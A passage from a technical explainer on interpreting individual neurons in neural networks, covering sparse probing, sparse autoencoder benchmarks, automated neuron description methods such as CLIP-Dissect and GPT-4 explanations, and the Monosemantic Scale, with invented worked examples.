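Suppose a researcher is looking for a French neuron and has computed these average activations on the training texts (all numbers in this example are invented):

| Neuron | French texts | Other texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
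| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Mean difference selects neuron A, even though B is more active on French texts. Logistic regression then gives a weight of 10 and a bias of −5, so the probe classifies a text as French when A's activation exceeds 0.5. The researcher tests the probe on 1,000 new texts, 100 of them French. A's activation exceeds 0.5 on 96 French texts and 24 others, which gives a precision of 96/120 = 0.80, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 score of 0.87.

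Suppose that most of the 24 errors are Spanish texts, and that another neuron, D, responds to Spanish. A 2-sparse probe can give D a negative weight. If this removes 18 of the errors but also loses one correctly detected French text, precision rises to 95/101 and F1 to 0.95. D improves the detection of French without encoding French, so being included in a good $k$-sparse probe does not show that a neuron encodes the feature.

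### How far optimal selection answers the objection

Optimal sparse probing avoids the ranking that Antverg and Belinkov worried about. If the search proves that no other set of $k$ neurons gives the probe a lower loss, a bad selection cannot explain a low score. A probe with only a few weights also has little capacity to memorise its training data.

The guarantee was narrower in practice because, to save time, Gurnee and colleagues limited the optimal search to the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer and stopped it after 60 seconds. The search often reached this time limit when $k$ was large. Even within those 50 neurons, "optimal" refers to the training loss at a particular setting of the probe, not to accuracy on new data.

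Their comparison suggests that the choice of method matters little for single neurons. These are F1 scores on held-out data, averaged over models and features, using the best layer for each:

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
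| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |

With larger sets, the two methods that consider neurons jointly have a small advantage, probably because scoring neurons one at a time can select several that duplicate each other. The comparison somewhat favors mean difference, though. Gurnee and colleagues first used it to cut every layer to at most 1,024 candidates, so no method could find a neuron that mean difference had excluded.

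### The features and models

Gurnee and colleagues tested well over 100 yes-or-no features in ten collections:

| Collection | Features | Example | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 9 | French | Parliamentary records |
| Programming language | 9 | Go | Code-recognition software |
| Source of the document | 9 | US patents | Divisions of the text corpus |
| Part of speech | 16 | Verb | Annotated sentences |
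| Grammatical dependency | 29 | Subject | Annotated sentences |
| Morphology | 22 | Past tense | Annotated sentences |
| Plain text | 11 | All capitals | Pattern matching |
| Compound words | 21 | "Social security" | Text search |
| LaTeX (typesetting code) | 14 | Denominator | Mostly pattern matching |
| Facts about people | 17 | Is a politician | Wikidata |

Only the three grammatical collections required people to annotate text word by word. For the others, software or existing records supplied the labels. Labels for text can take much less work to produce than Broden's hand-drawn masks, but someone still has to decide which features to look for and what to contrast them with. For "social security", the contrasting texts ended in "social" followed by another word, or another word followed by "security", so a neuron that detected only one of the two words would do badly.

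The researchers ran the probes on every layer of seven Pythia models, from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion (524,288 neurons). They measured F1 on held-out data and weighted the training examples so that the two classes counted equally. Because most features were present in a minority of examples, this weighting favours recall over precision. When a probe has high recall and low precision, the cause may therefore be partly the weighting, as well as a neuron that is polysemantic or encodes a broader feature than the label describes.

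Some features had no single neuron that detected them well. Sparse probes did poorly at detecting false statements. Their accuracy kept rising up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe was detecting signs of an unexpected continuation rather than falsehood. Prefixes and suffixes also lacked a sparse representation, perhaps because the token's embedding already contains this information.

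### Context neurons and what averaging hides

A feature like "the text is French" belongs to a whole passage, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over the passage before training the probe. This loses information about where the neuron fired. A neuron that activates at 1 on every French token has the same average as one that activates at 5 on every fifth token and 0 elsewhere. The probe could not distinguish the two, even though the second might respond only to French nouns.

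To check this, they recorded the token-by-token activations of the neurons that the probes had selected. Several, which they call context neurons, did respond to most tokens in the right context and to few tokens outside it. Besides the French neuron, they found one for code in the programming language Go and one for documents from the US patent office.

Context neurons may help a model distinguish between identical tokens that call for different continuations. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron in Pythia 1B activates on it only in Go code. Setting context neurons to zero hardly changed prediction error outside the matching context.

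Gurnee and colleagues had expected to find dedicated neurons for context. Contexts can overlap, and they affect predictions throughout a text, so interference between them is more harmful than interference between two-word phrases. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so neurons can share many such phrases with little risk of confusing them.

The researchers' doubts about proving the French neuron monosemantic also apply to the other context neurons. For example, many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments, so "Go code" may not exactly describe what the Go neuron detects. Random samples and averages would also miss a rare second feature, so finding one would require searching for strong activations in text where nobody expects them. Labels let researchers test for features they thought of, but showing that a neuron is monosemantic also requires ruling out features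 they didn't think of.

### Superposition or a composite feature

If the best single neuron detects a feature badly but a set of several neurons detects it well, the feature may be in superposition, spread over polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it might instead be a composite of simpler features, each with its own neuron.

One kind of composite is a union. For example, a model may have no neuron for "is an athlete" but separate neurons for baseball players, basketball players and so on. Each would have low recall for athletes in general, but together they would cover most athletes. Researchers can distinguish a union from superposition by checking which neurons fire together. In a union, usually one neuron fires for each athlete, whereas in superposition the whole group fires whenever the feature is present.

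An intersection is harder to recognise. Suppose a model has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players, each with an activation of 1 or 0. A probe that adds the three activations and requires a total above 2.5 detects "is a living female soccer player" perfectly, while any one of the neurons alone would have low precision. But the three "social security" neurons described earlier also fire together when their phrase is present, and their sum identifies it in the same way.

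The other inputs that activate each neuron distinguish a composite feature from one in superposition. The feature is composite if one neuron's other inputs are all living people, and in superposition if they are unrelated phrases. A researcher can investigate this by probing for the suspected components separately, and Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. Probing this way only works if someone thinks of the right components, and it is harder if the components are in different layers, which their probes did not combine.

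Their evidence for superposition in the compound words includes more than the probe results. They found unrelated phrases that activate the selected neurons. They also showed that single neurons detected compound words better than random mixtures of neurons did, so the feature was not spread evenly over the layer. As the researchers allowed the probe more neurons, its loss fell steadily and then levelled off. They suggest that the number of neurons at which it levelled off may indicate how many the model uses for the feature.

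### Sparse probing as a benchmark

Researchers now also use sparse probing to evaluate sparse autoencoders, whose units are supposed to match individual features better than neurons do. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes it among eight tests of autoencoder quality. For each of 35 classification tasks, the method selects the $k$ units with the largest mean difference and trains a probe on them, focusing mainly on $k=1$. If a single unit detects a profession or programming language well, the autoencoder has isolated that feature without having seen its label.

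The autoencoders all clearly beat probes trained on the same number of raw channels. Those probes scored 0.65 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. But they were an easy baseline to beat, because the channels came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual channels have no particular reason to line up with features.

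Shabalin and Piotrowski compared MLP neurons with the learned units of transcoders, networks that imitate a layer with a larger set of units. They used 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Neurons in these newer models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so the researchers treated each sign as a separate feature and kept only the strongest activations for each token. The neurons did as well as or better than the units of all eight transcoders tested.

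The exceptions were tasks that involved two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a further test on 1,500 of these. Neurons still seemed to do very well, with an average AUC of 0.988. They then looked at the text in a large corpus that most strongly activated each selected neuron or transcoder unit. This text contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time for the transcoder units and almost never for the neurons. In the same check on Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. A neuron can therefore score almost perfectly on a labelled test set while mostly responding to something else, as Gurnee and colleagues had found with a much smaller set of phrases.

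The benchmark scores are also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeats the SAEBench tests on the same autoencoder with different random seeds and estimates that two 1-sparse scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. With the 113 tasks and a more carefully tuned probe, the threshold fell to 0.004. This version was the most reliable of the tests examined, but it still distinguished poorly between variants of the same autoencoder design.

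A gain on the smaller set of tasks may also not carry over to the larger one. The autoencoders in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's sparse probing, but beat them only marginally on the larger set of 113 tasks.

Composite features complicate these benchmarks too. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as "capital L or lower-case l". An autoencoder with a perfect unit for each case would score poorly on a 1-sparse test. To allow for this, he includes combinations of known features when testing the benchmarks on artificial data. In a separate test on the first letters of words, Karvonen and colleagues increase $k$ one step at a time and count a new unit as part of the feature if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This rule handles a feature that has split into several units, but it could also count a unit that helps only by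 ruling out errors, like the Spanish neuron in the invented example.

### Whether the selected neurons are the only ones

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons, because once one neuron is in the probe, a second with the same information adds nothing. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by re-examining "H-neurons", a small group of neurons that earlier researchers had reported as signalling that a language model is making up an answer.

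Cavus and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a probe with an L1 penalty on measurements from all 348,160 MLP neurons. On biomedical questions, eight neurons were enough for an AUC of 0.97, but on a set of general web questions, four neurons reached only 0.63.

The identity of the neurons was much less certain. Of the 22 neurons they checked across three sets of questions, 19 correlated above 0.7, positively or negatively, with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the resulting sets had an average overlap (intersection over union) of between 0.45 and 0.69. Replacing the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty left at most a quarter of the original selection among the top-ranked neurons.

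Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on trivia questions slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues conclude that researchers should distinguish detecting a feature from localising it. A sparse probe can show that a few neurons are enough to detect a labelled feature even when many others would have worked nearly as well.

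## Describing a neuron without a labelled dataset

A probe can only find neurons for features that somebody has chosen and labelled. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describe a neuron that activates on grass near animals but not on other grass, a feature few people would think to label.

Researchers can still name such neurons by using large pretrained models. A model trained on captioned images can replace the labels by estimating how well any phrase fits any picture, and a model that writes text can replace the feature list by proposing the phrases. Researchers still need inputs to probe the neuron, but these can be any unlabelled images or texts. Adding a concept is also easier, because researchers can add a word to a list without any labelling instead of drawing new masks, as Broden requires.

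### Labels from image–text similarity

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) keeps the word list but does not use human labels. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training pulled each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so the inner product of an image's embedding and a text's embedding measures how well the text fits the image.

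CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

1. Take $N$ unlabelled images and $M$ words. Compute the concept-activation matrix $P$, whose entries are the inner products of the image embeddings $I_i$ and the word embeddings $T_j$:

$$P_{i,j}=I_i\cdot T_j$$

2. Run the same images through the network under study. Average each of the neuron's activation maps to get one number per image, and collect these numbers in a vector $q_k$.
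3. Compare $q_k$ with every column of $P$, and name the neuron after the word whose column is most similar.

Each column of $P$ does the job that human labels do in Network Dissection. Here is an invented example with four images and three words:

| Image | "Dog" | "Grass" | "Car" | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 4.1 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
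| Football pitch | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 3.8 |
| Parked car | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.2 |

The neuron is active on the two images with high values for "grass", so it gets that name, although nobody has marked which images contain grass.

The results depend a lot on how one measures similarity in the third step. Cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng got better results from a score based on mutual information:

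$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m,q_k)=\log p(t_m\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t_m)$$

$B_k$ is the set of images that activate neuron $k$ most. The first term is high if the word $t_m$ fits those images, and the second favours words that are unlikely for images in general. The final version gives each image a probability of belonging to $B_k$ instead of using a sharp cutoff.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the names on output neurons, whose correct names are known. On 267 output neurons of a scene network, CLIP-Dissect chose exactly the right name for 58% and Network Dissection for 44%. Both used Broden's images and concepts, but only Network Dissection used the labels. Output neurons give one number per image, which again puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it was built to compare maps.

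The word list made a large difference. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the average similarity between the assigned names and the true class names was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common English words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names themselves. CLIP can evidently pick out the right word very reliably if the list contains it, but nobody knows whether the list contains the right word for a hidden neuron.

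### Descriptions without a word list

MILAN, a method by Hernandez and colleagues, writes a phrase for each neuron instead of choosing a word. It represents the neuron by 15 images that activate it strongly, with the active regions marked. A captioning model then describes what the regions have in common. Ordinary captions describe one whole image, so the researchers had to collect their own training data. Three people described the image set for each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, producing some 60,000 descriptions.

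A model trained on these descriptions tends to prefer safe, general phrases. MILAN corrects for this with much the same formula as CLIP-Dissect, choosing the description $d$ that maximises

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the neuron's image set and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Suppose the captioning model gives "grass" a probability of 0.10 for some neuron and "grass near animals" a probability of 0.06. Across all neurons, people write "grass" 2% of the time and the longer phrase 0.01% of the time. The scores are then −1.52 and −0.97, so the more specific phrase wins.

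Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on all but one network and compared its descriptions of the remaining one with those people had written. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on a measure of similarity in meaning across four networks, against 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection, though it had the advantage of having been trained on descriptions in the same style. It sometimes mislabelled unfamiliar things as familiar ones, describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, or used vague phrases like "similar color patterns".

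Describe-and-Dissect needs neither a list nor human descriptions of neurons. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, assembled it from existing models:

1. *Add crops.* Find the images that activate the neuron most, cut out the regions where it is active, and add these to the probing images. This helps when the neuron responds to a small detail.
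2. *Propose descriptions.* Have an image-captioning model, BLIP, describe each of the most activating images and crops. Then have a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, summarise what the captions have in common in five candidate descriptions.
3. *Choose one.* Have an image generator, Stable Diffusion, make ten pictures of each candidate and run them all through the network. The best candidate is the one whose pictures rank highest by activation, with an adjustment for how closely they resemble the original images according to CLIP.

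The third step can expose coincidences in the probing images. For example, if every shark in them is swimming in blue water, their captions cannot show whether the neuron responds to sharks or to blue water, but new pictures of each can. In a crowdsourced comparison, raters picked Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best more than twice as often as they picked the best earlier method's.

### Testing the names on new images

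CLIP-Dissect, too, names every neuron, even when no word fits. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*. They studied a model that other researchers had trained on about 200 hours of video recorded from one young child's point of view and transcripts of what adults said to the child. Ke and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect with a list of some 30,000 words and found neurons for objects that the transcripts never mention, such as "rug".

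But CLIP-Dissect also gave some neurons names that did not fit the images that activated them most. Ke and colleagues call these labels spurious. They ran the method on a copy of the network whose convolutional layers had random weights. The names of the trained network's neurons covered slightly less than 50% of the object classes in a test collection, and the names of the random network's neurons covered about 28%. More than half of the trained network's coverage is therefore not evidence that it learned from the child's experience.

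Some of the names were still informative. Ke and colleagues used the activation of the neuron named after an object to pick that object out of four images. This worked 77% of the time for objects absent from the transcripts, compared with 25% for guessing. The test was somewhat generous because it included only classes for which they had found a neuron, and because CLIP-Dissect had used images from the same collection to name the neurons.

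*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built around discarding bad names for neurons. It first selects neurons whose activation at the 99th percentile is at least ten times their median, treating neurons without such peaks as having no clear preference. It then clusters crops from each neuron's 20 most activating images and uses CLIP to choose two concepts per cluster from a fixed list. Finally, it generates pictures of each concept with Stable Diffusion and measures the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures on which the neuron exceeds a threshold that only 1% of the probing images reach.

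For one ResNet-18 neuron, the method proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so only the second survived. Ji and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on a ResNet-50. The second column below gives the average activation rate for neurons in the next-to-last layer, and the third the similarity between the names of output neurons and the true class names:

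| Method | Mean activation rate | Similarity to true names |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% | 0.707 |
| MILAN | 46.1% | 0.719 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.5% | 0.760 |
| CLIP-Dissect (3,000 words) | 57.9% | 0.787 |
| Select, Hypothesize and Verify (3,000 words) | 86.3% | 0.791 |

The large lead in activation rate comes partly from the filter. Ji and colleagues discard every name whose rate is below the average, then recompute the average. If half the names had a rate of 90% and half a rate of 30%, this would raise the mean from 60% to 90% without improving any name. Without the verification step, their method scored 72.9%, which still excludes the neurons that failed the selection step. The method's main contribution is identifying unreliable names. On output neurons, where the right answer is known, it was barely ahead of CLIP-Dissect, and with Broden's concepts as the list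 it was slightly behind.

The table also ranks Describe-and-Dissect below CLIP-Dissect, although raters had preferred Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions. The two tests measure different things, because a rater can see whether a description fits the images shown, but not whether new images of the same thing would activate the neuron.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring neurons in language models

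For language models, the best-known method is that of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to describe neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. The method has no feature list, and GPT-4 does the work of a labeller too:

1. *Explain.* GPT-4 receives five text excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, each 64 tokens long, with the activation of every token. It writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
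2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 receives the explanation and some text, but not the activations, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
3. *Score.* The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Take an invented neuron and one short sentence, with activations on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Token | Actual | Predicted from "French cities" | Predicted from "travel" |
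|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| train | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| from | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lyon | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| reached | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Paris | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| early | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The explanation "French cities" scores 0.99, while "travel" scores only 0.30 because it wrongly predicts high activations for "train" and "reached". This method uses the simulated activations as labels, which are more detailed than yes-or-no labels. GPT-4 can produce them for any explanation it can interpret.

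Bills and colleagues ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. About 1,000 explanations, or 0.33% according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), scored 0.8 or higher. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations more strictly and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates.

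OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Later methods have built on the same three steps. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends them to neurons that respond to images, text or both. Choi and colleagues (2024) generated several candidate descriptions for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and used a simulator to score them. These descriptions scored higher than human-written ones on automated measures, which GPT-4's explanations had not done a year earlier.

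### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single short explanation describes a polysemantic neuron poorly. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model list everything that might activate a neuron, split the list into single conditions, and group similar conditions into clusters. Each cluster gets its own description. The model then rewrites each description for up to five rounds, making eight attempts per round and keeping the one with the best simulation score.

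Liu and colleagues tested this on four layers each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. They got about five descriptions per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other models. The average score per layer ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, which was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than without the rewriting. Some increase was expected, because the rewriting step selects descriptions by the same kind of score. The researchers tested only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so the figures may not hold for typical neurons. The scores also can't be compared directly with the GPT-2 results, because most of the variance in such scores comes from choices made in setting up the pipeline, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

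Several descriptions of a neuron may refer to a single feature. Choi and colleagues' method had described one Llama neuron in terms of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla, often mentioned alongside a university. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns associated with a notable institution, and any populated place in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses about how broad one feature is than three separate meanings.

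*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights instead of its activating texts. A language model ends with a matrix that converts its internal vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying this matrix to a neuron's weights shows which tokens the neuron is most closely associated with. For a polysemantic neuron, these tokens are a mix of unrelated ones. ROTATE searches for directions close to the neuron's weight vector that have extreme scores for only a few tokens, and treats each direction as one component of the neuron.

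The method uses text to describe the components but not to find them. A language model describes each component from its top tokens and matching texts, and another step merges these descriptions into one for the neuron's positive activations and one for its negative activations.

Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE's descriptions with Choi and colleagues' descriptions for 150 random neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model judged which description better explained why a given text activated the neuron. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of the comparisons, depending on the layer. Its advantage was smaller on the most activating texts, where it nearly tied with a simpler method that showed a language model the neuron's top 20 texts and its associated tokens. Descriptions based on the highest activations thus seem to miss much of what moderately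 activates a neuron, as clustered explanations had already suggested for image networks.

Other researchers now translate whole activation vectors into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that techniques for monitoring a model's activations directly have become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

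### Where the features come from

The main objection to describing neurons this way is that the predefined features have not gone away. They have moved into the training data of the describing model:

| Method | Feature list | Labels | Where knowledge of the features comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1,197 concepts | Human-drawn masks | The labelled images |
| CLIP-Dissect | Any list of words | Image–text similarity | CLIP's captioned images |
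| Select, Hypothesize and Verify | Any list of words | Image–text similarity, then generated images | Training data of CLIP and the image generator |
| MILAN | None | None | 60,000 human descriptions of neurons |
| Describe-and-Dissect | None | Generated images | Training data of four pretrained models |
| Bills and colleagues | None | Simulated activations | GPT-4's training data |

CLIP learned which words go with which pictures from captions, so it is unlikely to recognise a visual feature that captions seldom mention. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect sometimes gives a neuron too high-level a name. This is to be expected of a model trained on captions, since people are more likely to caption a photograph "zebra" than "stripes". The image generators also have gaps. When Ji and colleagues studied a network trained on satellite images, Stable Diffusion's pictures looked quite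 unlike real aerial views, and the mean activation rate fell from 84% to 75%.

Gaps in what the describing model can recognise are also harder to notice than gaps in a published list. A reader can look through Broden's concepts and see that vertical rails are missing, but nobody can list all the features that CLIP or GPT-4 can recognise. Nor can a reader tell from a fluent phrase such as "noodle dishes" that the model lacked the right words.

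Some evidence suggests that how well a model describes features depends on more than its general ability. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model or a variant of it explains that model's features better than other models do. This may be because the two have similar activation vectors rather than because they know the same concepts. The explaining models read activation vectors directly, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, improved once the researchers had trained a layer to align the vectors with its own. The result concerns internal features generally, so it may not carry over to a model that reads only texts and one neuron's activations.

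Despite this objection, the newer methods still differ from a fixed list. A description can combine familiar ideas in a way nobody planned for, such as "grass near animals". The describing model also only proposes a name, which can be tested against the neuron's activations on new inputs. Describe-and-Dissect and the method of Ji and colleagues both use this test to reject descriptions that are plausible but wrong.

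Such tests cannot supply a description that the model was unable to propose. OpenAI suggested that some neurons may represent a single concept that people have no word for. Any explanation of such a neuron would score badly, as would any short explanation of a neuron with a dozen unrelated meanings. A researcher therefore could not tell from the scores alone whether a neuron was monosemantic or polysemantic.

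## Scoring a neuron from its activation values or weights alone

The methods described so far are all meant to identify the feature a neuron responds to. Wang and colleagues didn't need to identify it, because they only wanted to weaken monosemantic neurons during training. They suspected that such neurons limit the performance of large models.

Labelled data are poorly suited to scoring neurons during training, partly because there is no common list of features. Every training step also changes the network's weights, so a match between a neuron and a feature can go out of date, and checking it means running the labelled inputs through the network again. Wang and colleagues formally define a neuron as monosemantic if it activates on every input with a certain feature and on no other inputs, which amounts to a precision and a recall of 1, but applying this definition still requires a feature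 list and an activation threshold. They therefore looked for a score that needs neither and is fast enough to compute for every neuron at every step.

### The Monosemantic Scale

Their solution, the Monosemantic Scale, compares a neuron's new activation $z$ with its $m$ previous ones:

$$\phi(z)=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2},\qquad \bar z=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}z^{[j]},\qquad S^2=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(z^{[j]}-\bar z\right)^2$$

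The score is the squared distance between an activation and the neuron's mean activation, divided by the neuron's variance. A score of 9 means the activation lies three standard deviations from the mean.

The score is based on the assumptions that a monosemantic neuron activates rarely, because most inputs do not contain its one feature, and that its value is far from its mean when it does activate. Rare activation keeps the mean close to the neuron's resting value, which justifies measuring from the mean.

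The direction of the deviation does not matter, and each neuron is compared only with its own past. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with five neurons that all have a standard deviation of 1:

| Neuron | Mean so far | New activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Neuron 1 counts as the most active, although its value has dropped and neuron 2 has the highest value of the five.

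### Updating the score during training

Calculating the mean and variance from scratch at every step would require storing all past activations. Wang and colleagues instead keep only the current mean $\mu_m$ and variance $v_m$ of each neuron and update them when a batch of $b$ new activations arrives:

$$\mu_{m+b}=\mu_m+\frac{b}{m+b}\left(\mu'_b-\mu_m\right)$$

Here $\mu'_b$ is the mean of the new activations, so the running mean moves part of the way towards it. The new variance combines the spread within the old activations, the spread within the batch and the distance between the two means:

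$$v_{m+b}=\frac{1}{m+b-1}\left[(m-1)\,v_m+b\,v'_b+\frac{mb}{m+b}\left(\mu'_b-\mu_m\right)^2\right]$$

The batch's own variance, $v'_b$, divides by $b$ instead of $b-1$.

Suppose a neuron's first three activations were 0, 1 and 2, which gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The next batch contains the activations 1 and 7, so $\mu'_b=4$ and $v'_b=9$. The update gives

$$\mu_5=1+\frac{2}{5}\times 3=2.2,\qquad v_5=\frac{1}{4}\left[2+18+\frac{6}{5}\times 9\right]=7.7$$

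Computing directly from all five values gives the same result. The amount of computation per update depends only on the batch size, however long training has run.

Wang and colleagues score each batch before they update, so the 7 scores $(7-1)^2/1=36$. If they updated first, it would score only $(7-2.2)^2/7.7\approx 3.0$, because the 7 itself raises the mean and, above all, the variance. A second 7 in the next batch would also score about 3.0. The neuron still responds to the same things, but the value 7 has become less unusual.

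Activations from early in training are a poor guide to the network's current state, so after a set number of batches, $n_f$, the update treats the whole past as if it were only $n_f$ batches long. From then on, the newest batch has a weight of $1/(n_f+1)$. Wang and colleagues also ignore the earliest scores, because the estimates are unstable at first, and add a small fraction of the layer's average variance to each denominator. Without this addition, a neuron whose activation hardly ever changes could get an enormous score for a tiny fluctuation. In their 2025 follow-up, they report that very small variances also made the gradients unstable when they tried to use the score as a training penalty.

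The scores are quick to compute, but finding the highest ones in a large layer takes longer. In the follow-up's tests, the original method lengthened each training step of a 2.8-billion-parameter model by 27%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to sorting. Their new method compares each score with a threshold that adjusts automatically during training, and it lengthened each step by 1.5%.

### What the scale measures

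The formula gives a score for one activation, not for a neuron. The obvious way to score a neuron would be to average over many inputs, but this gives nearly the same answer for every neuron. Over the $m$ activations that determine the mean and variance, the average is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi\left(z^{[j]}\right)=\frac{1}{S^2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(z^{[j]}-\bar z\right)^2=\frac{m-1}{m}\approx 1$$

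Each neuron's scores average 1, so a neuron with a few very high scores must have many below 1. The scores can rank activations, such as those of all the neurons in a layer on the current input, but a neuron's average score cannot be used to rank neurons because it is the same for all of them.

What a high score means is easiest to see for a neuron that is either on or off. Suppose it outputs $a$ on a share $p$ of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is $pa$ and its variance is $p(1-p)a^2$, so its score when it is on is

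$$\phi=\frac{(a-pa)^2}{p(1-p)a^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The height of the activation cancels out. All that remains is how often the neuron is on.

A neuron that encodes one feature present in 10% of the inputs therefore scores 0.9/0.1 = 9. A neuron that encodes five unrelated features, each present in a different 0.1% of the inputs, is on for 0.5% of them and scores 0.995/0.005 = 199. The polysemantic neuron's score is 22 times as high as the monosemantic neuron's.

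Something similar is true of neurons that are not simply on or off. Since a neuron's scores average about 1, at most one input in 199 can have a score of 199 or more. A high score therefore means that the activation is rare among the inputs, but it doesn't show whether the inputs that cause it have anything in common.

Real neurons also fluctuate while they are off, which limits how high the score can go. The last column of this table adds random noise to the on-off neurons, with a standard deviation one fifth of the height of the activation:

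| The neuron responds to | Share of inputs | Score when on | Average score when on, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 10% | 9 | 6.5 |
| Five unrelated rare features | 0.5% | 199 | 22.9 |
| One rare feature | 0.1% | 999 | 25.3 |

With noise, the scores of a neuron that encodes one rare feature and a neuron that encodes five are hard to tell apart, and the neuron that encodes a common feature still ranks last.

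Wang and colleagues make a related observation about information. If a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, the neuron is least informative when its value equals its mean. The information in an activation (its "surprise") is then

$$-\log P(z)=\tfrac{1}{2}\phi(z)+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(2\pi S^2\right)$$

so for such a neuron the score is a direct measure of how surprising an activation is. But a normally distributed neuron need not encode any feature at all. Pure noise would still score above 9 on about 0.27% of inputs, and in a layer of 2,048 such neurons, five or six would do so on any given input.

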